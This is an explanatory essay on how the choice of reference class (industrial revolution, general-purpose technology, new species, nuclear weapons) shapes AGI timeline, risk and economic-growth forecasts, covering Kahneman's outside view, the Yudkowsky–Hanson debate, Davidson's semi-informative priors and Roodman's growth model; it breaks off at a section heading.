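# How the reference class chosen for advanced AI steers forecasts and policy

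## What a reference class is and why the choice matters for AI

A reference class is the set of past events that a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question. For example, an insurer sets a new driver's premium from the accident record of other drivers of the same age in the same town. Those drivers are the reference class, and the share of them who crash in a year is the base rate, the frequency of an outcome within the class. Forecasters of advanced AI have no earlier arrivals of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, to count, so they first have to decide which part of history to use instead. The usual candidates are the Industrial Revolution, the appearance of a new and more capable species, nuclear weapons, and general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which spread through most of the economy, keep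 improving and prompt further inventions.

A forecast of whether the people who live through the arrival of advanced AI will be better off for it depends on what AI is compared with. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* compares it with the largest technological revolutions, which left the first generations worse off. Agriculture brought more food but also about ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives. Death rates in Britain rose sharply in the mid-1800s, even as industry made goods cheaper. But vaccines, modern sanitation and infection control helped people almost immediately, and a forecaster who compares AI with those would be optimistic. The essay also raises the possibility that the right comparison is the emergence of a smarter species. Humans would then be in the position other animals were in when humans appeared, and the question would be whether humans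 survive.

The essay favors technological revolutions as the reference class, but its evidence is thin. ChatGPT supplied the cases other than agriculture and industry, and was then asked whether each did harm at first, which the essay admits was a leading question. The essay also concedes that the cases are so few and so different that a reader's own view of what is changing could easily outweigh the base rate.

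### The inside view and the outside view

The case for trusting base rates comes from psychology, and its best-known example is an attempt to write a textbook. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he then asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

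Kahneman next asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had done after reaching the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox already knew all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on. The book took eight years, and no school ever used it.

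Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named these two ways of thinking the inside view and the outside view. Someone taking the inside view forecasts from the details of the case at hand, which here were the outline, the chapters already written and the pace so far. Someone taking the outside view forecasts from the record of similar cases. In Kahneman's version of the method, the forecaster starts from the base rate and then adjusts it using facts about the case. Someone guessing the height of a woman from New York City should start from the average for women there, and go up on learning that her son plays center for his school's basketball team. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and doesn't base his argument on it. He claims more generally that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

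*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes people's neglect of the record, even when they have it, to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique. A forecaster who does this anchors on the plan, which describes what happens if things go well. Divorces, illnesses and quarrels with ministries are each too unlikely to include in a schedule, but over several years some of them will probably happen. The paper concludes that the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate" than the inside view when both are applied with equal skill. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) quotes this line to defend using the outside view on AI.

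Businesses and planners have since used this method. Koller and Lovallo, in the McKinsey Quarterly, describe a group that built up a forecast for an investment step by step and arrived at a median expected return of about 50%. When the members looked at the most similar investments, they found that their forecast was more than double the usual return. Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in very large projects, keeps a database of them. According to the chapter *The outside view*, forecasters typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and planners have used the database for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. In each of these examples, people could look up a set of cases that nearly everyone would accept as the same kind of thing.

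### The reference class problem

Often nobody can. Suppose a friend opens a café on Mill Street and a bank wants to know the chance that it will still be open in five years. The bank has these (invented) records:

| Reference class | Opened | Still open after five years | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafés in the town | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Businesses of any kind on Mill Street | 20 | 15 | 75% |
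| Businesses this friend has started | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The new café belongs to all three classes, so the bank gets three different answers. More data will not help much. Records from a thousand cafés would make the first percentage more precise, but the bank still would not know whether to use it. Narrower classes resemble the new café more closely but contain fewer examples. If the bank combines the descriptions, it gets the class of cafés that this friend has opened on Mill Street, and the only member is the new café, whose five years have not started.

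A sensible banker might still settle on 40%, reasoning that cafés have more similar costs and customers than the assorted shops on a street do. That reasoning is fair, but it relies on a belief about what makes cafés fail, so the outside-view forecast now depends on an inside-view judgment.

The reference class problem, as Hájek (2007) defines it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, is that we can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Philosophers usually raise this as an objection to frequentism, the theory that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues that the rival theories have their own versions of the problem, including the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief. So a forecaster does not avoid the problem by calling a probability a personal judgment.

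In *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries* (2023), the podcaster Joseph Walker asked Kahneman how to pick a reference class. Kahneman said that the textbook had been an easy case and that a film was harder, with no single answer to whether one should count the director's other films or films of the same genre. He thought Flyvbjerg would recommend taking several classes and looking at the statistics of each. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they differ, "you need to do some more thinking". For AI, the statistics differ enormously from one class to another.

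### Reference classes, analogies and metaphors

People arguing about AI draw on the past in three ways that are easy to confuse, and they have used nuclear weapons in all three. The first is a reference class, a set of similar cases used to calculate a frequency. A forecaster might list every invention that informed people once feared could end civilisation, nuclear weapons included, and count how many did. The second is an analogy, which draws a lesson from one or a few cases without giving a frequency. A diplomat might recall that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites, and conclude that the United States and China could do the same with data centers. The third is a metaphor, or frame, such as a headline that calls the competition between AI companies an arms race. It makes readers think of rivals and weapons before customers or prices.

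The distinction matters because each kind of argument has to be challenged differently. A critic can dispute the forecaster's list of cases or recount it. To challenge the diplomat, a critic has to find a difference that makes the lesson inapplicable, such as that satellites can photograph a missile silo but not a piece of software. A metaphor contains no definite claim to refute, though it may still sway people. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law and policy, has catalogued dozens of analogies for AI.

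In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a strict test for whether past cases are similar enough to a new one to base a forecast on them. The new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. A new textbook project passes this test, but AGI does not pass in any class so far proposed. For example, AGI differs from the steam engine more than the steam engine differs from the electric motor. By this standard, most “outside views” of AI are analogies, though some include numbers.

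### Four comparisons

Each of the main comparisons picks out something real about AI and passes over something else.

| Comparison | What it resembles in AI | What it leaves out | First question for a forecaster or official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Machines take over work on a scale that changes how the whole economy grows | Steam engines did not make plans or help design better steam engines | How fast will output grow, and who loses on the way? |
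| General-purpose technology, such as electricity | Uses in every sector, with gains that depend on firms reorganising | AI that acts by itself, or that speeds up its own improvement | How long will adoption take, and what slows it? |
| A new, more capable species | Something that pursues goals and may outdo humans in getting resources | People design, train and sell AI; no one designed *Homo sapiens* | Can humans stay in control? |
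| Nuclear weapons | Civilian and military uses, possible catastrophe, rivalry between states | Software copies cheaply, and AI has countless everyday uses | Who can get it, and who can stop them? |

The last column shows where a comparison starts to steer policy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology as a risk, to the Industrial Revolution as a transformation, and to personal computers, the internet and mobile phones as the next step in a series. The nuclear comparison leads Makrehchi to outside audits, incident reporting, export controls and safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe to use. The industrial comparison leads to retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. The two sets of measures hardly overlap because they address different harms, such as someone making a pathogen and a translator losing work.

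Makrehchi wants governments to prepare for all of it at once, and acknowledges that the nuclear comparison has limits. A bomb needs rare materials and a large industrial plant, whereas an AI model can spread at almost no cost once someone releases its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Treaties modeled on arms control may therefore be too slow.

In the same paper, Makrehchi also makes a weaker argument from the outside view. He lists seven upheavals, including writing, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange and nuclear weapons, and observes that societies absorbed every one into new institutions. But only a surviving society can draw up such a list, so it could not include the kind of event that pessimists fear. The Columbian Exchange also seems to fit the pattern mainly from the European side. It came much closer to ending the societies of the Americas, where imported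 diseases killed enormous numbers of people.

The comparisons with electricity and with the Industrial Revolution seem similar, and writers on AI policy have often used the term "transformative AI" for both. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collected the definitions then in use. Holden Karnofsky, who directed grants for the foundation Open Philanthropy, had defined the term in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other writers used it for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and some for the effects AI was already having on business in 2018.

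These are very different amounts of change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish them by how many parts of life a change affects (generality), how basic those parts are (fundamentality) and how much happens in how short a time (extremity). The agricultural and industrial revolutions rank very high on all three. Electricity affected nearly every part of life, but it did not remake civilisation as farming did or change measures of human welfare as sharply as industrialisation did. Nuclear weapons changed war between great powers suddenly and permanently, but affected far less of life than electricity did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose keeping "transformative AI" for change on the scale of a single general-purpose technology and using "radically transformative AI" for change on the scale of the two revolutions.

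If one forecaster expects transformative AI in 2030 and another in 2060, they may not disagree, because the first may be thinking of a change like electricity and the second of one like the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that domesticated plants came before the agricultural revolution and steam power before the industrial one, so AI on the scale of electricity might be an early stage of something larger. But that pattern rests on two cases, and most general-purpose technologies led to no such revolution.

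### The dispute over method

Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could destroy humanity, and the economist Robin Hanson were already arguing on a mailing list in October 2005 about whether anyone should use reference classes to forecast AI. Yudkowsky (2005) wrote in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that an outside view needs a class so obvious that nobody has to argue for it, and that no such class exists for the arrival of AI. He added that people who offer analogies instead tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be.

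Hanson replied that loose comparisons can still be useful, and that anyone who tries hard enough can bias any method. For events without precedent, he proposed collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and checking how often those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson could guess the result before collecting the cases, and asked why he shouldn't instead count predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N.

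By 2010 the debate had moved to the blog LessWrong, where a contributor called taw had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Taw classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world and gave their success rate as zero. Yudkowsky's reply, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this kind of argument "reference class tennis" and illustrated it with examples. Hanson's class was the few great accelerations in history. The human population doubled every 860 years under farming, and the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years, from which Hanson projected that the next era would double its output every week or two. Yudkowsky could answer with a different class, the origin of life and the origin of human design, which suggests that people who expect things to go on much as before will look foolish. Whatever happens,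 someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their example.

His deeper complaint was that people used the outside view's success on ordinary problems to end discussions about self-improving AI that the evidence had not settled. He accepted that the outside view works for homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, and when researchers asked when they had finished earlier essays, they also said one day before. A forecaster who knows that can reasonably set aside a student's new plan. But the students' punctuality is no reason to stop listening to arguments about self-improving AI.

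Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than one projection would suggest, and had never tried to end the debate. He placed the inside and outside views on a continuum. Outside views rest on surface features whose usefulness is widely known, while inside views rest on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He thought the important question was how well grounded the concepts are, and he doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" were grounded well enough. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but said that one of Hanson's posts had done so.

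Hanson's doubt is serious because the objection to reference classes does not make the inside view reliable. Yudkowsky's best evidence for the inside view is engineering. In *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), a dialogue between Plato and an invented sceptic, the sceptic notes that before any craft had landed on the Moon, engineers had to calculate in detail which of many possible designs could do it. Yet the sceptic admits that those engineers understood their parts very precisely, and nobody understands the parts of an AGI that well. The sceptic argues more convincingly that two people who disagree about an internal process can look for a test, while two people with rival "self-evident" classes have no way to continue the argument. Plato fairly replies, at the end of the dialogue, that an argument that is easier to conduct may still end in agreement on something false.

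Kahneman's own remarks support neither camp. He told Walker that forecasting the development of AI "makes very little sense", and that people so rarely predict the distant future correctly that the subject is hardly worth discussing. In the same answer, he took the inside view and predicted that a diagnostic AI working at about a doctor's level would soon overtake the doctor, because AI systems can pool what they learn.

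Freitas-Groff gives the fullest reply to the charge of "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on the class that favors its view. Forecasters should start with a base rate and then adjust it, which is also how Kahneman described the method. Even when no class is perfect, some are more plausible than others, and the spread of their estimates suggests a reasonable range. This is of limited help for AI, because different ways of combining the classes put the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is compatible with almost any policy, and it can still exclude the true probability if the right comparison is not on the list.

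Freitas-Groff's other point still holds despite these difficulties. Comparing the classes shows what a forecaster has to assume to reach a high or low estimate. The estimates rise as the forecaster gives more weight to what humans did to other animals, and most of the classes do not support a probability of extinction above 50%. A forecaster who goes above 50% therefore needs an argument based on how AI systems work, while one who puts the risk near zero has to explain why humans' treatment of other animals is the wrong comparison.

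## Tom Davidson's 2021 estimate of when AGI would arrive

In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined several reference classes to estimate when AGI would arrive. His report, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, gave AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. He thought other plausible assumptions could produce anything from 1% to 18%. His definition of AGI also required the AI to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

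Davidson asks readers to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. Once a year this person hears how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson deliberately leaves out AI's achievements, such as chess programs and language models, and asks what chance this person should give to AGI by 2036. He calls the answer, 8%, a prior, meaning a starting estimate that a forecaster then revises using everything else they know, so it isn't his full opinion.

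### Laplace's rule of succession

Nobody has built AGI, so its base rate is zero, but treating that rate as its probability would rule out every invention that doesn't exist yet. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this problem while considering whether the sun will rise tomorrow. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, the probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). You get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days on which the sun rose.

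Applying the rule to AGI means counting each year of research as a trial. By 2020 there had been 64 trials, all failures. The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66. If that year fails too, the chance drops to 1 in 67, and so on. The chance of success at some point in the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson rejects that figure because the same rule gives implausibly high chances of early success when applied in 1956. With only the two imaginary trials to go on, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The 64 failures since then lower the estimate, but from a starting point that was much too high, so 20% is too high as well. The early figures also depend on how long a trial lasts, which ought not to matter.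 If each trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI within the first ten years is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%.

Davidson keeps Laplace's arithmetic but changes the imaginary record by setting two numbers. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, which Laplace's rule sets at 1/2. The number of virtual successes, Davidson's term for the imaginary ones, determines how quickly the estimate falls as real failures accumulate. If a forecaster starts at 1 in 100 with one virtual success and 99 virtual failures, a century of real failure lowers the estimate to 1 in 200. With ten virtual successes and 990 virtual failures, the estimate falls only to 1 in 110, because the imaginary record is ten times as long as the real one. Davidson found the larger drop more sensible and used one virtual success for most of his calculations.

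The sum then becomes short enough to do by hand. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the year after 64 failures is 1/(N + 64). The chance of 16 more failures in a row is

(N + 63)/(N + 64) × (N + 64)/(N + 65) × … × (N + 78)/(N + 79) = (N + 63)/(N + 79),

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. So the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, is 16/(N + 79). Laplace's N is 2, which gives 16/81, or 20%. If N is 300, the answer is 16/379, or 4.2%.

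Under the formula, decades of failed research are only weak evidence that AGI is far away, though people often cite them as a reason to think so. A forecaster who starts at 1 in 300 has moved only to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure. Davidson points out that anyone whose estimate for 2036 is well below 5% must have got there mainly by believing, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

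### The four reference classes

The forecast now depends almost entirely on N, which Davidson estimated using four reference classes. The table gives the values he drew from each class and the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from the formula.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to develop | 1/3000 (lower bound), 1/300 (conservative), 1/50 (optimistic) | 0.5%, 4.2%, 12% | Most informative |
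| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 cases in which a field achieved its goal, after a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he tried to allow for them in his conservative value, which gives a field a 25% chance of reaching its goal within a century. The optimistic value gives it 50% within 50 years, and the lower bound about 3% within a century. These percentages can't be calculated from the 11 cases. He picked ones that seemed reasonable in light of the list and worked backward from each to N.

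The second reference class is a check on the method. Researchers are trying to build other transformative technologies besides AGI, and if each gets a high first-trial probability, the model predicts that too many will arrive. Davidson assumed that ten were in progress in 2020 and that the expected number to arrive in a decade was below 0.5. These assumptions limit the first-trial probability to less than 1/100, though he had very little confidence in the exact number.

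The third class limits the probability of AGI in a given year to that of all transformative developments combined. Davidson assumed that two such developments have occurred, and that the chance of another rises with the pace of technological progress. He concedes that there may have been none with an impact comparable to AGI's.

Only the last class, mathematical conjectures, has a proper dataset. The research group AI Impacts took a list of conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, noted when each was posed and settled, and updated the list in 2020. Bergal estimates in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share still open halves about every 117 years, which gives an open conjecture roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. The list has biases, since people may forget old unsolved conjectures and may remember others because they were unusually hard. The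 bigger problem is relevance, because Davidson doubted that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI. He gave this class the lowest rating even though it had the best data.

Davidson used no formula to combine the classes. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 with 1/300 as his best guess, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 4%, with a range of 1.5% to 9%. (The explainer Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the chance by 2036. A true first-trial probability of 4% would produce about 15%.)

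The 4% came only loosely from the reference classes. Davidson says he chose these four because he could get a usable number out of them, not because they were the most relevant. He also says he sometimes adjusted his inputs to fit what seemed a reasonable final answer. The classes are more useful for ruling out extremes. He saw little case for a first-trial probability under 1/3000 or over 1/50, though even between those limits the chance of AGI by 2036 varies by a factor of 24.

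### How 4% became 8%

The rest of the estimate comes from the growth of AI research, which doesn't depend on the reference class. A calendar year is a crude unit of research effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, and they had far better computers. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation with two other kinds of trial.

In the first of these, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Davidson estimated from the number of published papers that this total was growing by about 11% a year. For comparison, he used 4.3%, the average growth of the US research workforce from 1930 to 2014. Growth of 11% a year produces about two and a half times as many 1% increases as growth of 4.3%, so the 64 years of failure count as about 160 ordinary years and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance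 of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. The estimate doubles instead of growing two and a half times because the extra past failures offset some of the extra future attempts.

In the second, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI training run so far. This had grown even faster. The price of computation fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, and OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest run at the time, cost around $4.6 million. Davidson considered a cautious scenario in which the largest run by 2036 costs $100 million and an aggressive one in which it costs $100 billion. Weighting the two equally gave him a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate rose partly because some versions start counting failures late, so few past failures count against AGI. Some of these versions are anchored on the computation done by brains or by evolution.

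Starting the count earlier lowers the estimate only modestly if early years are given less weight. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting each year since then as one trial lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 0.2%. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the years before 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 trials, and the estimate fell to about 3%.

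For his final estimate, Davidson gave each of the three kinds of trial a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible a weight of 10%. He then reduced the weight on versions that had made AGI likely before 2020, since it had not arrived. The result was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. To get 1%, he started from 1/1000, ignored computing power and put 20% on impossibility. To get 18%, he started from 1/100, relied mostly on researchers and computing power, and put most of the weight on versions that count from about 2000. He set the weights by intuition and published a calculator for readers to try their own.

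### Whether research is a series of trials

Unlike a lottery ticket, research doesn't have the same chance of success from year to year. There was practically no chance of AGI in 1957 because researchers lacked the computers and most of the ideas, and the chance grew as they acquired them. Davidson discussed this objection with two reviewers, Jeremy Strasser and Alan Hájek, the philosopher whose account of the reference class problem was described earlier.

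Davidson agrees that the assumption is false but argues that it makes little difference. He built other models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so the yearly chance starts near zero and climbs for decades. He set each one to give the same chance of AGI in the first 100 years as the simple model. Their forecasts from 2020 on were roughly similar. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% if AGI takes a single achievement, 5.4% if it takes two and 6.9% if it takes 100. He concluded that the result depends mainly on the inputs and that a different model would probably change it by less than a factor of two, though he did not consider the argument conclusive.

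This is a good defense of the mathematics, but it relies entirely on the first-trial probability, the number with the weakest support. It also works only because the person in isolation has no idea how many achievements are still missing. In one of Davidson's examples, which uses Laplace's generous starting point, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement is missing and 0.8% if three unrelated ones are. Anyone who follows AI has some view about what is missing, and that view could easily outweigh everything in the table of reference classes.

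Davidson offers a simple way to include a little of this knowledge. A reader in 2021 who was sure, from the AI of the day, that AGI was more than five years off could count the years to 2025 as failures in advance, which lowers the 8% to 4.6%. This step is safe only if technologies rarely leap ahead without warning. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) provides a base rate for such leaps. It examined 38 trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives, and found that 32% of them clearly included a single advance worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons, for example, delivered about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy per unit of weight.

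However, the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat 32% as a loose upper bound. The same data contain only about one such jump per thousand years of a trend, so a jump within any particular five years looks very unlikely. The rate also depends on what counts as one technology. In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one of the investigators got a rate of 42% from a different list, then noted that some entries were as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad category contains many technologies, so it has many more chances to include a jump, which suggests that the rate for a single technology is much lower.

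### The estimate compared with forecasts in 2026

If nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, the person in isolation should now have lowered their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4.6%. People who can see the AI systems have mostly raised their estimates. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to what Davidson meant by AGI. The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the same group, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

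In June 2026 a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and most of them expected it before 2100. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 was only 20%, but he defined AGI differently. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel's definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee also discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, so it is unclear how anyone will score the prediction.

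None of this refutes Davidson, because events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen, and he told readers to adjust for what they knew about AI. But the adjustment can be large. To go from 4.6% to 50%, a forecaster has to think that the evidence from AI itself is about 20 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as it is if AGI isn't. That may well be justified. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. Still, a forecaster who ends at 50% is relying very little on the reference classes.

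The evidence that moved Lifland and colleagues most was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Davidson's 2021 model leaves out this feedback because its researcher-years count only people. Once AI does part of the research, effort can grow much faster than the number of researchers, and each advance makes the next one easier to reach. A newer model by Davidson, one of the simple models that Lifland and colleagues consulted, does include this feedback. It predicts superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in about a year if improvements in software alone can sustain the acceleration.

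AI has also started to change one of the four reference classes. The Jacobian conjecture, a problem almost 90 years old, concerns functions built from polynomials, which move each point in space to another. It states that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, the function is reversible, so no two points can end up in the same place. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, Levent Alpöge, a Harvard mathematician who also works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in July 2026 that was found with the company's model Fable. Fortune (2026) reports that the determinant in the counterexample is −2 everywhere, but the function moves three different points to the same place. The conjecture is therefore false, and AI Impacts' list counts a disproved conjecture as settled, just like a proved one.

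On August 1 OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by Astra, a model it had not yet released, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians see a phase transition in what AI can do in their field.

The 1 in 170 figure reflects how long conjectures lasted when people had to settle them. A forecaster who repeats the count in a few years will probably find that conjectures are being settled faster, which would raise the first-trial probability for AGI under Davidson's method. But the speedup would come from improvements in AI, so the forecaster would be using AI's progress to predict AI's progress and calling it an outside view. This hardly affects Davidson's own estimate, since he gave the conjectures the least weight. The same problem could arise with scientific fields, the class he trusted most, because they will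 also reach their goals sooner if AI does more of the work.

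## Growth forecasts that treat AI as another industrial revolution

The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Growth stayed near that rate even as cars, antibiotics and personal computers arrived, so an economist who thinks of AI as one more useful technology expects about 3% in future. An economist who thinks of AI as another industrial revolution looks further back, to a time when the growth rate rose many times over. That economist has to take seriously a rate of 30% a year or more, which AI forecasters call explosive growth.

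A tenfold difference in the growth rate makes a far larger difference to the eventual size of the economy. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years and is a third larger after ten. An economy growing at 30% doubles in 2.6 years and is almost 14 times as large after ten. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, gives the example of electrification, which took 70 years in Britain and the United States, from 1880 to 1950, and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

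### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson's class of great accelerations, which Yudkowsky attacked in the dispute over method, comes from an attempt to fit a curve to the whole of human history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output going back two million years and looked for periods in which the economy doubled at a steady pace. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, but population gives a rough idea of it because most people lived close to subsistence until the last few centuries. In his revised draft of 2000, Hanson found three periods of steady doubling, which he calls growth modes.

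| Growth mode | Time to double | Speedup over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | Same range as above |

The last row comes from dividing 6.3 years by each of the earlier speedups. The first speedup compares the growth of the hunting economy with that of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, even though Hanson admits that brain size is not economic output. The world economy has never doubled every 6.3 years. It doubles about every 15, but Hanson's model gets the lower figure by treating the present as the middle of a slow change from farming to industry.

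Hanson also tried a simpler model, which fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%). It splits the modern period into two growth modes. The first took over in about 1730 and doubled every 58 years, and the second took over in about 1903 and doubles every 15 years. These speedups are only about 15-fold and 4-fold, so the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Counting the early industrial period as a separate revolution changes the forecast by a factor of up to 80.

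In 2008 Hanson presented the argument to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He gave economic doubling times of roughly 250,000, 900 and 15 years, and said the next would be a week to a month. That range does not follow from the article's figures. The speedups he lists are between 60-fold and 250-fold, and dividing 15 years by those gives three weeks to three months. He probably still had the six-year figure in mind.

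The record of past growth modes suggests how fast a new one might be, but not what would cause it. Hanson then arrives at AI by elimination. Farming, energy, transport and construction are each such a small part of a rich economy that even a huge improvement in one of them would not change overall growth much. Wages, however, make up about two-thirds of income, so a machine that could do most human work would affect nearly everything. This is an inside-view argument about how economies work, and someone could accept it without believing in growth modes.

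Hanson is less confident in his dates than in his growth rates. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings as the earlier modes, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates around 2070 or as late as 2162. When he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, it gave nearly the same doubling time for industry but put the changeover 40 years later.

### One smooth curve

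*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by Davidson's colleague David Roodman, treats the same history as a single acceleration. It starts in 10,000 BC, when about four million people each produced $400 worth of goods a year, and ends in 2019, when world output was about $74 trillion. On average, the larger the economy became, the faster it grew.

If that pattern continues, output becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose an economy takes 24 years to double, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The following doublings take 12 years, 6 years, 3 years and so on. The total never passes 48 years, so output would become infinite within that time. The curve that best fits Roodman's data behaves in much the same way. Even after he added random shocks, such as plagues and wars, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

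Roodman thinks the infinite output in the model shows that it leaves out something that will start to matter. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the model projected a collapse instead of an explosion. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and that the range of possible futures is wide. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, population growth peaked in 1968 and then fell by half.

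The curve also fits poorly in the two periods that matter most to the argument about AI, the Industrial Revolution and the decades since 1990. Roodman tested whether the model could predict each data point from the earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of his simulations, and output at all four points since 1990 was lower than the model predicted. The Industrial Revolution was therefore more abrupt than a smooth curve implies, which favors Hanson's steps, and recent growth has been slower than either the curve or the steps would suggest.

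### Why AI might restart the acceleration

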